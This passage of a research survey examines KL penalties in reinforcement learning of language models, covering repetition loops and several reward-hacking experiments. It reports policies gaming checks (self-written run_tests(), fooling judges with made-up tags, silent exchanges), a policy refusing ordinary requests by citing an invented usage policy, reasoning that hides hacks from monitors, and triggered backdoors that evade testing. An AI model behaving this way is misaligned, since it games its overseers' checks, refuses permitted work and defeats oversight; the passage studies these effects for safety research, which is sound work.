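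With the copying prompts, a few heads strongly favoured the next token of the loop and some others opposed it. With the natural prompts, many heads each contributed a little and none opposed it significantly. Two heads were active in both cases, but with the natural prompts they peaked only once the text contained about two copies of the loop. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repetitions of a natural loop may trigger the copying heads.

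A later revision of the paper follows the two kinds of repetition through training. Repetition in response to copying prompts relies on a dedicated network of attention heads that specialise gradually. Natural repetition appears early in training and has no clear circuit. Mahaut and Franzon interpret natural repetition as a fallback for when the model can't find useful information in the prefix. That interpretation would fit the finding by Pipis and colleagues that a reasoning model looped more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

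One of Mahaut and Franzon's own measurements fits less well with the idea that repetition is a fallback under uncertainty. In the original experiments, the model gave natural loops a high probability from the first cycle, while its confidence in the copying prompts started low and rose. In later cycles, both kinds of loop had a high probability. But Mahaut and Franzon had kept only the sentences that led to loops and had extended the prompts to the point where the loop began, so the model might have been uncertain earlier and become confident by then.

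If this account is right, continuation KL should be low for both kinds of loop, and entry KL should be lowest on prompts the reference model struggles with.

Repetition doesn't always sustain itself, however. Language models asked to repeat a single word many times often drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) links this failure to attention sinks, in which heads put a very large share of their attention on the first token. A policy that repeated one word could therefore have a higher continuation KL than a policy that repeated a sentence.

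### Training data or trained weights

Circuits explain how a model repeats text, but not why training produced those circuits. Some researchers blame the training data, and Vera Zúñiga (2026) summarises two versions of this view in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*. Fu and colleagues (2021) blamed high-inflow words, which are likely to follow many different words, so generated text keeps returning to them. Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 on portions of five datasets sorted by how repetitive they were, and found that repetition in the training text correlated strongly with repetition in the output. They also showed that the link was causal by blocking some of the attention to repeated words during training. In their view, repetition in the data explains both the high-inflow effect and self-reinforcement.

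The other view attributes repetition to the trained network's copying circuits and repetition features. The two views are compatible, since training data shapes the network. Aoyama and colleagues showed how by training 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred in the context and how reliably the same token followed it. Induction heads formed only when the combination of frequency and reliability was high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, the heads never formed, however often tokens recurred.

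Aoyama and colleagues varied repetition within a single context, which teaches a model that copying works. Repeating whole documents across a training set can instead weaken copying, because the model can memorise the documents. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) reports that small attention-only models trained on heavily repeated data became worse at copying, including on a test that repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* up to eleven times.

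Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, and repeats this with only the latest two tokens as input. It uses 96 starting pairs per model and counts how many lead to one token repeating forever. A model is a "funnel" if at least 30% of the starts lead to such repetition and at least 30% of the starts end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels.

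Training data and model size didn't determine the result. Pythia-160M and GPT-Neo-125M are similar in size and were both trained on the Pile, but the process settled on a repeating token from 43% of starts in Pythia-160M and 5% in GPT-Neo-125M. Larger models in the two families showed the same contrast. In six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the most common endpoint was the newline token. The Pythia models then kept producing newlines, while the GPT-Neo models went on to produce other tokens. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the data determines where the process tends to go, and that something about the trained network determines whether it stays there.

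The census can't identify that something, because the two families also differ in tokenizer, optimiser and the order of the training data. It also can't refute Li and colleagues' experiments, because it covers only finished models. It does compare Pythia-410M with a version trained on a dataset with near-duplicates removed, which is the closest it comes to changing the data. Both models were funnels, but the second went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back. The census results on high-inflow words match Li and colleagues' findings. When Vera Zúñiga compared endpoints with equally common words, the endpoints had unusually high inflow in only one of 13 models.

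Induction heads can also do almost nothing in a two-token window, because they need an earlier match to copy from. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens in a companion study, four of six models no longer settled on a repeating token. The census therefore measures something different from the long loops that lower the per-token KL in reinforcement learning.

### Shared circuits and the KL penalty

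The dispute about what causes repetition makes little difference to the KL penalty, because the policy usually starts reinforcement learning as an exact copy of the reference model. Both models then begin with the same tendency to repeat, whether it comes from the data, induction heads or something less well defined. Unless training changes the relevant components a lot, both should favour the same next token once a loop has started.

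This is an inference from the studies above, none of which compared the copying circuits of a policy and its reference before and after reinforcement learning. The census includes one related result. In Vera Zúñiga's companion study, instruction tuning greatly improved a model's ability to follow instructions but left its funnel classification unchanged. This is weak support because the training was of a different kind and the classification relied on the same two-token test.

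The reference's habit of copying lowers the continuation KL, and circuits it shares with the policy can lower it further. If the reference gives the loop's next token a probability of 90%, the per-token KL is 0.105 nats for a policy that always writes that token, about 0.017 nats for one that writes it 95% of the time, and zero for one whose predictions match the reference's exactly. A policy with the same circuits as the reference can therefore stay in a loop for some time with almost no penalty, even if it was never trained to.

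To test whether shared copying circuits cause the agreement, researchers could disable the induction heads in the reference model alone and rescore the policy's looping responses. If so, the per-token KL should rise much more inside the loops than on ordinary text. The test would also need to disable random heads as a control, because Doan and colleagues found that this reduces looping too.

Two models may not need to start from the same weights to continue the same loop. Induction heads form early in training in transformers of all sizes with at least two layers, so separately trained models can learn to do this. Yu and colleagues studied a student and teacher that were different networks from the same family, and their predictions still nearly matched inside loops.

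## Reinforcement learning experiments with KL penalties and limits

In at least one experiment, a policy learned to exploit the difference between entry KL and continuation KL. Under a hard limit on sequence KL, it used most of the allowed KL to start a repetitive pattern, which then continued with little further KL. Most other experiments vary the strength of an ordinary KL penalty and don't measure repetition. In some of these, hacking looked much the same at every strength, while in others the penalty prevented hacking but also removed much of the benefit of training.

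### A teacher that learns to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. The policy wrote the teacher's side, and the base model, Mixtral-8x7B, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference for KL regularization. A small classifier rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that rating as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

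An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Rewards add up over the episode, so many empty exchanges can earn more than a few friendly ones. If, hypothetically, an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, then 256 tokens can hold six ordinary exchanges, for a total reward of at most 6, or 32 empty ones, for a total of 16.

Cohen and colleagues first used the standard fixed KL penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never started learning. They then switched to a hard KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode.

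To enforce the budget, they trained a single layer on top of Mixtral. At each token, this layer proposes a new distribution a and sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. The program mixes a with Mixtral's own distribution b,

π = α · a + (1 − α) · b

and searches for the α between 0 and 1 at which the KL divergence of the mixture from b equals the chosen amount. It then draws a token and subtracts that token's log-ratio from the budget. However large the reward, it can't raise this limit.

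With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to make the teacher say nothing, and Mixtral then left the student's replies empty too. A large share of the total KL came from the first few turns, and later silences added very little. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fits more exchanges into an episode and also adds KL only about once. With 10 nats, the policy couldn't change the spacing or make silence certain, but it used almost all of its budget to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

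GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The 95% confidence intervals are between 2 and 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat policy | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat policy | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat policy against 20-nat policy | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

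Cohen and colleagues also doubled the episode to 512 tokens, kept the total KL budget the same and trained for another 3 million steps. This halved the KL available per token, but the policies didn't behave more normally. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows the same average KL as 10 nats over 256, about 0.04 nats per token, yet the teacher was silent more often. They advise developers to think in terms of total KL instead of KL per token.

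They also argue that the base model's training text doesn't explain the teacher's silence. A KL of 10 nats corresponds to something the base model does once in 22,000 tries, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to a student. If they are right, the policy is closer to the base model than to the people whose text the base model learned to predict.

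This is a guess about the data, and the figure of 22,000 applies only to a policy that is silent in every episode, which the 10-nat policies were not. A policy that is silent in half of its episodes could stay within 10 nats even if the reference were silent in only one episode in two billion.

The student model also made silence unusually easy to sustain. A human student would probably have asked what was wrong, but Cohen and colleagues generated the student's replies at a temperature of 0.05, which is close to greedy decoding and therefore prone to loops. The student's tokens don't count towards the policy's KL.

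The experiment covers one task, one base model that is now about three years old, and six usable runs. Three runs had a KL budget of 20 nats and four had 10, but Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because it learned to collect much less reward. They trained only the added layer, so a fully trained policy might find better strategies within the same budget. The experiment also doesn't directly test Theorem 1.

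The experiment also has no control for the reference model's tendency to repeat itself. Such a control would keep the task, reward and budget the same, use a reference model that copies less readily, and test whether the policy can still reach silence. The transcripts show that the policy exploited a low-KL repetitive pattern, but not how much of the hacking would remain with a different reference model.

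### Repetition as a reward hack

Policies can also learn to repeat themselves because the reward favours it. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) came across this in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* while trying to fix a different hack. They trained models on requests with added constraints, such as a required word count, and a program checked only the constraints. The policies learned to meet more of them with short answers that barely addressed the request.

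As one possible remedy, they added a bonus for responses that the frozen reference model finds likely, given the request without its constraints:

bonus = 0.1 · exp( average log-probability per token )

The policy received the bonus only if it met at least one constraint. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

| Training reward | Constraints met | Quality | Reference log-probability per token | Tokens per response |
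|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint checker only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Checker plus likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Checker plus capped bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the likelihood bonus, the policy wrote long, repetitive responses, and the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71% to 18%. At these averages, the bonus rose by only about 0.03, while the checker could award up to 1. But when several responses to a prompt meet the same constraints, a small bonus can decide which one GRPO favours.

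The last row of the table shows the final method, CALIF. It gives a fixed bonus only if the response's average log-probability lies between those of two answers generated by the reference model, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. Above the upper limit, the policy gets no reward at all. Without that limit, quality fell to 3.51 and responses grew to 780 tokens.

The likelihood bonus isn't a KL penalty, but the two overlap. For a single prompt, the definition of KL divergence gives

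−KL(π ‖ ρ) = E[ log ρ(y | x) ] + H(π)

where H is the entropy of the policy's distribution over responses. A KL penalty therefore also favours text that the reference finds likely, but its second term favours variety, which the bonus leaves out.

The other difference is that the bonus averages over tokens, while sequence KL sums over them. Multiplying the average length by the average per-token log-probability gives roughly −730 nats for the untrained model's responses and −1,140 for the repetitive ones. A bonus based on the total would probably have been higher for the untrained model's responses, though higher still for very short ones. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against rewarding a per-token average than against penalising sequence KL.

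Repetition also appeared in creative writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. In the baseline, a judge model scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The judge's scores rose steadily, but the policy's win rate against the untrained model on a fiction benchmark levelled off early, at around 55% to 65%. Its stories repeated more short word sequences than before, and some contained stray non-English tokens. The policy's entropy fell to 73% of its starting value.

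The training objective in that paper has no KL term, so the baseline doesn't show whether the repetition would have occurred with a KL penalty. Motwani and colleagues' own method compares pairs of stories and adds a new criterion every 100 steps. With this method, entropy stayed at 93% of its starting value, and the trained model won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model. When they added a KL term, the win rate fell to 50.5%, about what two identical models would get.

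Reinforcement learning can also reduce repetition. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reason about a response and then score it. After imitating a stronger judge, these models produced malformed output 5% to 10% of the time, for example by repeating tokens or never stopping. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, using a reward of −1 for an invalid score, cut this to less than 1%.

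### Over-optimisation and penalty strength

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need a second score that represents true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton established this approach in 2022 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They designed one reward to serve as the real one, trained policies on a simpler proxy for it, and used the KL divergence from the initial model to measure how far optimisation had gone. According to Cohen and colleagues, the real reward followed a roughly quadratic curve, rising then falling as the KL grew. Liu and colleagues note that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the real reward.

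One possible explanation is that a penalty changes only how far the policy moves along the curve. If so, it can keep the policy from going past the peak, but so can stopping training earlier. To do better, a penalty would have to steer training towards better responses at the same KL.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with newer models. They used gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses from 0 to 9, as a stand-in for true quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict its scores, then trained policies with the judges' scores as the reward. When the judges scored responses without reasoning first, most policies eventually reached the top score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

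They then varied the KL penalty while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with their largest judge of this kind, which has 14 billion parameters. They report that every weight they tried (0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) led to reward hacking similar to what they saw with no penalty.

Policies trained with judges that reasoned before scoring, and with no KL penalty, also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the Llama policy did so by refusing ordinary requests. Its responses cited an invented usage policy that banned the request, then praised the refusal. One response that kept restating that the request broke the rules received a 9 from gpt-oss-120b. The same policy scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. These results exposed a problem with the measurement itself, since a plot of gpt-oss-120b's scores would have shown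 steady improvement.

In other experiments, a stronger penalty did reduce hacking, but mainly by preventing training from changing the model much. Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the constraint checker as the only reward and varied the KL weight from 0 to 0.05. At 0.05, response quality matched the untrained model's score of 3.98, but the share of constraints met rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. CALIF met 28.8% at about the same quality.

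How the KL penalty is implemented may explain some of the disagreement between experiments, because the estimator that GRPO normally uses penalises very rare tokens much less than the intended KL would.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found clearer benefits from KL penalties. They compared three kinds of proxy reward, using Qwen2.5 models as the policies. For general instructions, they used a reward model and measured how often the policy's response won against a fixed reference answer, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. For grade-school mathematics, they used either a language model judge or a program that checked the answer and its format, and measured accuracy on test problems.

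| Proxy reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Reward model, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language model judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
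| Program, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The fifth row has the strongest result in favour of a KL penalty. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it. Policies trained on the judge without regularisation learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, even though the judge had access to the correct answer. With the answer-checking program, which is harder to fool, the KL penalty made little difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's accuracy by 8 percentage points.

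This pattern supports Lambert's explanation for why developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers. It conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results less than it may seem to. In the reward-model experiments, Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best penalty strength at each model size and stopped training early based on the win rate. Liu and colleagues used a fixed set of penalty weights and followed long runs, up to 1,200 steps in their main experiments. A penalty that only delays hacking would look useful with early stopping but ineffective in a long run.

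Gradient regularisation (last column) penalises the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, and they observed that the gradient grew as hacking began. Their proof assumes continuous actions instead of tokens, and they warn that the method could favour a hack that lies in a flat region. They did not measure repetition, so it is unclear whether a repetitive loop would lie in such a region.

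Another experiment replaced the reference with the current policy at regular intervals, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. In theory, this only weakens the penalty. The optimal policy for the original reference ρ is proportional to ρ · exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to ρ · exp(2r/β), which is the optimum for the original reference at half the penalty. After i rounds, the effective penalty is β/i.

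Resetting the reference model worked better than weakening the penalty. On Reddit summaries, a Pythia model with a billion parameters won 78.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries when trained with resets, and 62.2% when trained with a fixed reference model. No value of β closed the gap. How much a policy hacks therefore depends on the path training takes as well as its final distance from the original model. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets leads to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate.

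### A coding hack that the penalty prevented

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, report the clearest case of a KL penalty stopping a hack. The setting comes from *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by Ariaw, Engels and Nanda that compares ways to prevent reward hacking. Qwen3-4B solves programming problems whose prompts name a function, run_tests(), that will evaluate the solution. But the model can write this function itself, and if its version runs without an error, the solution earns the same 3 units of reward as a correct one.

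Zhao and colleagues counted a response as a hack if its solution was wrong and it defined its own run_tests() that passed. They gave both the ordinary KL penalty and their own variant, persona-preserving regularisation, a weight of 0.05. The table shows the results with the system message they used in training, which described the model as an expert Python programmer.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking rate |
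|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| No penalty | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| Ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

The ordinary penalty eliminated the hack under all four system messages tested. Without a penalty, the policy hacked in 53.6% of responses even when the message told it not to. The penalty's effect on accuracy is less certain. Training raised accuracy by 7.4 percentage points without a penalty and by 2.7 points with the ordinary penalty, but the spread between runs is almost as large as the 7.4-point gain, and the test set has only 150 problems. With no system message, training without a penalty did not raise average accuracy.

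The penalty probably worked by keeping the policy from trying the hack often enough to learn it during the 200 updates of training, rather than by outweighing the hack's reward. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward advantage of 3 units at β = 0.05 offsets a response being e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶, times less likely under the reference. GRPO rescales rewards, so this is only a rough guide, but a hack this simple is unlikely to be that rare. If the penalty worked by limiting exploration, it might fail with much longer training or a hack that is easier to discover.

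The hack is also a single short function, so it has no long repetitive stretch over which the per-token KL could fall. The experiment is good evidence that a KL penalty can stop a rare, one-off hack, but it doesn't test the weakness that the silent teacher exploited.

### Preserving the default persona

An ordinary KL penalty compares the policy with the reference on the training prompts, which is also where the policy has to change to solve more problems. Persona-preserving regularisation makes the comparison on prompts without a system message instead. The policy writes responses y to these prompts, and training minimises

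L_RL + w · E[ KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ ρ(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss under the training message, w is the weight of the penalty, and x is a prompt with no system message. The policy has no direct penalty for changing its responses under the training message.

Zhao and colleagues reason that a model's default persona, the character it takes on without special instructions, influences its behaviour under every other prompt, so a new behaviour spreads widely if training changes that persona. To test this, they fine-tuned 120 models on four behaviours, using a range of system messages. They measured how far each message moved a model's internal activity from its default state before training. The further it moved, the less the new behaviour tended to spread to other messages. The average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

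In the coding task, the method reduced hacking to nearly zero and kept most of the accuracy gain. With weights from 0.01 to 1, hacking stayed at or below 0.7% unless the system message explicitly encouraged the exploit. Larger weights mainly lowered accuracy.

Surprisingly, hacking disappeared even under the training message, where the penalty doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a policy that rarely hacks by default also rarely tries the hack during training, so reinforcement learning has little to reinforce. Their fine-tuning experiments support this. When they trained Qwen3-4B directly on examples of reward hacking, the same kind of regularisation lowered hacking under other system messages from an average of 69.5% to 10.7%, but hacking under the training message was 74.2%, slightly higher than without it.

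The method may therefore hide a hack that the policy learns, because the policy could hack under the training message and behave normally elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate a similar effect with backdoors, behaviours that a model should show only after a trigger phrase. When the trigger was a random code, the regularisation cut misbehaviour without the trigger from 49.3% to 4.6%, but misbehaviour with the trigger stayed at about 61%. A developer who tested such a model without the trigger would rarely see it misbehave.

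The method also doesn't help against loops, because if the policy began to loop under the default prompt, the continuation KL would be as low as with an ordinary penalty.

### Hacks that survive behind ordinary reasoning

A KL penalty can change the text around a hack without removing the hack. In June 2026, a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a short study on LessWrong titled *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The team calls this reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't match the output, for example if the model describes an honest attempt at a problem and then submits a hack.

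The team trained models on programming problems that the models could solve less than 2% of the time. In the system prompt, the team described three ways to cheat the tests and asked the models not to use them. The models learned to cheat with or without a KL penalty. In all three pairs of runs with Olmo-3-32B, the model trained with the penalty reasoned less faithfully. In the single pair with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it.

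The likely reason is that the reward depends on the code, not the reasoning. Reasoning about an honest solution resembles what the reference model would write, so the policy can lower its KL by reasoning that way while keeping the few tokens that carry out the hack. Consistent with this, the KL on the reasoning was much lower in the runs with unfaithful reasoning. When the team applied the penalty only to the code, about half of the reasoning became faithful. Deducting 0.5 units for unfaithful reasoning, compared with 4 for a successful hack, made nearly all of it faithful.

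The prompts may explain why the penalty failed to stop hacking in the UK AISI experiment but worked for Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' prompt named the function but didn't explain the exploit, and the untrained model never used it. The UK AISI prompt described the exploits, so the policy didn't have to discover them, and the reference model probably gave them a higher probability. Honest solutions also received almost no reward because the problems were so hard. The KL weights differed too, at 0.02 compared with 0.05, so comparing the two experiments doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt.

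The UK AISI team estimates that its KL term contributed about 2% to 3% of the total loss. The team cites a 2025 study by Vassoyan and colleagues in which a contribution as low as 1% constrained exploration. A weak penalty may therefore keep a policy from finding a hidden exploit but do little to stop it from using one that the prompt describes.

Developers often read a model's reasoning to catch hacking, so a penalty that makes the reasoning look normal can weaken that check while average KL stays low. However, the models with faithful reasoning showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour on separate tests, perhaps because reasoning openly about cheating makes the habit generalise more. The team calls its findings preliminary, and the same three exploits worked on every problem, which makes them easier to memorise than most real ones.

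## Other ways to measure distance from the reference model

Proposed replacements for the per-token KL penalty include limits on whole responses, other divergences and distances between embeddings. For detecting a repetitive loop, the formula matters less than which texts the method compares. Any distance between two next-token distributions is close to zero when both models make the same prediction. A new formula applied to the policy's own prefixes can change the penalty for entering a loop, but it can't detect a loop that the reference also predicts will continue. Detecting that loop requires comparing the policy's text with text the reference generates on its own.

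### Limits on the whole response

After the silent-teacher experiment, Cohen and colleagues advised developers to think in terms of total KL. Zhang and Ba found that penalising sequence KL doesn't help with reasoning models and agents, and they recommend a token-level penalty for these.

The two results come from different conditions. Cohen and colleagues used a reward that was easy to exploit and episodes of 256 or 512 tokens, and checked whether the policy still behaved normally. Zhang and Ba used long responses and rewards they consider reliable, and measured test scores. With a reliable reward there is little hacking to prevent, so the penalty mainly affects how well the policy learns.

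Zhang and Ba also used a different reference model. Instead of a frozen copy, they used a moving average of the policy's own parameters θ, updated at each step by

θ_avg ← η · θ_avg + (1 − η) · θ

If training keeps moving in one direction, this average trails the policy by about 1/(1 − η) updates, or 100 updates when η is 0.99, however far the policy has moved. The penalty therefore doesn't limit the total distance from the original model, as with the periodic resets in DeepSeek-R1. The full method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on olympiad problems to 53.9%, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. This is useful evidence about training, but it has little bearing on whether a penalty contains hacking.

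Response length probably explains part of the disagreement too. The sequence gradient includes a sum of later log-ratios, and the noise in that sum grows with the length of the response. If each log-ratio fluctuates independently by 0.3 nats, the sum fluctuates by about 1.5 nats over 24 tokens, the length of Ziegler and colleagues' continuations, and by 30 nats over 10,000 tokens. With β at 0.01, the 10,000-token sum adds noise of 0.3 to a reward that may be only 0 or 1.

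Long responses also make it hard to choose a total budget. Suppose a policy improves its reasoning by changing 2% of 10,000 tokens, at half a nat each. The improvement uses 100 nats, while the 1,000-token loop in the earlier example uses 11, so a budget that allows the improvement also allows the loop.

Sequence-level penalties don't always do worse on reasoning tasks. Shah and colleagues got their best mathematics results by putting the KL estimate in the reward, which penalises sequence KL. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of penalty on long responses with an unreliable reward, which is the case that matters most for containment.

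Two policies can also have a small sequence KL but differ greatly after a rare prefix. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no function of sequence KL can bound the largest per-token KL. The proof uses two policies that differ by one nat after a single prefix and agree everywhere else. If the sampling policy reaches that prefix with probability p, the sequence KL is p, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

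Li and colleagues discard a whole response from training if any token in it exceeds a KL threshold. Because they want to keep training stable, they compare the policy with the slightly different copy that generated the samples. If the same rule were applied to a frozen reference, it would discard an entire 1,000-token loop whose first token exceeded the threshold. It would miss a loop that the policy entered through steps too small to exceed the threshold. It also would not push an already looping policy back towards the reference, because a discarded response contributes no gradient.

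### Total variation and chi-squared

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

TV(π, ρ) = ½ · Σ | π(y | x) − ρ(y | x) |

Cohen and colleagues prove that total variation distance is a worse basis for a safety limit than KL. If a policy maximises the proxy reward within a total variation limit, the only actions it makes more likely than the reference does are optimal for the proxy reward. This holds even if the reference imitates the trusted people perfectly. Intuitively, moving 10% of the probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever actions receive it, so the policy moves as much as it can to the highest-scoring actions.

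Suppose a policy gives a 10% chance to a response that the reference model writes once in a billion tries. The total variation distance is 0.1 and the KL divergence is 1.7 nats. If the response is a thousand times rarer under the reference, the total variation is still 0.1, while the KL rises to 2.4 nats. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL because it becomes infinite if the response is impossible under the reference. But language models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so KL's only advantage over total variation in practice is that it rises slowly as the response gets rarer.

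The chi-squared divergence rises much faster. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ ρ) = E[ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] − 1

where the average is over the policy's own responses. A policy that always writes a one-in-a-billion response has a KL of 20.7 nats and a chi-squared divergence of about a billion.

The next table applies all three measures token by token to the loop of Bs, against the adaptive reference from the worked example.

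| Measure | 1st B | 11th B | 1,000th B | Sum over 1,000 Bs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 7.4 |
| KL, in nats | 4.6 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 11.4 |
| Chi-squared | 99 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 106 |

The three measures differ greatly at the entry to the loop and hardly at all inside it. The first B accounts for 13% of the sum under total variation, 40% under KL and 93% under chi-squared. A per-token chi-squared penalty would therefore discourage an abrupt entry far more than KL does, but would do no more than KL to end a loop that has already begun.

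Chi-squared also limits the heavy-tailed failure that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, if the proxy reward has finite variance under the reference. The average proxy reward can then rise by at most the square root of the product of that variance and the chi-squared divergence. In the earlier power-law example, chi-squared rises from about 10,000 to 100 million as the KL falls towards zero.

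### What a chi-squared penalty guarantees

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared to whole responses, treating each as a single action. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on a fixed set of human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO scores each response by the logarithm of its probability ratio z = π/ρ. The modified method replaces log z with z + log z, which amounts to penalising chi-squared and KL together.

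Replacing the KL penalty with the mixed penalty lowers the limit on how much the optimal policy can increase any one response's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the policy can multiply that probability by up to about exp(R/β) under the KL penalty and roughly 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty. When R is 1 and β is 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

With a suitable β, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

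J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(|Π|/δ) / n )

for a rival policy π*. Here J is the average true reward, n is the number of comparisons, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, V limits the range of rewards that the candidates imply, and ≲ leaves out constant factors. C is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference. The comparisons come from the reference's own responses, so a rival that mostly writes similar things has a small C. The learned policy then needs relatively few comparisons to do almost as well. Methods such as DPO lack this guarantee, because the data they need depends on the worst-covered policy they could choose.

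The guarantee concerns errors from having too few comparisons. It assumes that people's choices follow a standard statistical model of preferences based on true reward. If they systematically prefer flattering or misleading answers, the method learns that preference. The bound is also loose when rewards cover a wide range, because the factor e^(2R) grows quickly.

A simple model from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of limiting probability ratios. A base model usually writes a good output, but 0.1% of the time it writes one of several bad ones, which a judge wrongly scores one unit higher. The judge looks accurate on typical samples, with a mean squared error of only 0.004. Yet with β at 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty writes bad outputs 96% of the time. Under the mixed penalty of Huang and colleagues, the figure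 would be about 0.9%.

Dandapanthula and colleagues keep the KL penalty but correct the judge. They ask experts to label outputs from a distribution that favours the rare outputs a trained policy might exploit. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the output it labels. Under their assumptions, about 1,540 labels from this distribution remove the problem with 95% confidence. With 70,000 labels on ordinary base-model samples, the trained policy would still write bad outputs at least 72% of the time, with the same confidence.

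The limit on ratios also applies to good responses. If the reference model finds a correct proof once in a million tries, and the penalty lets training raise that probability by a factor of at most 11, the trained model will find the proof no more than 11 times in a million on average. Training is then almost useless for learning to write the proof. Such a limit may be acceptable for a policy that summarises posts, but not for a reasoning model with a reliable checker.

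Whole-response chi-squared is even harder to use for long responses, because it is always at least exp(KL) − 1. In the earlier example of 1,000 tokens of ordinary prose, with a KL of 50 nats, chi-squared is at least 5 × 10²¹. A limit strict enough to exclude a loop would also exclude nearly any useful change to a long response. Developers could apply chi-squared to each token instead, but it would stay close to zero inside the loop, as in the table.

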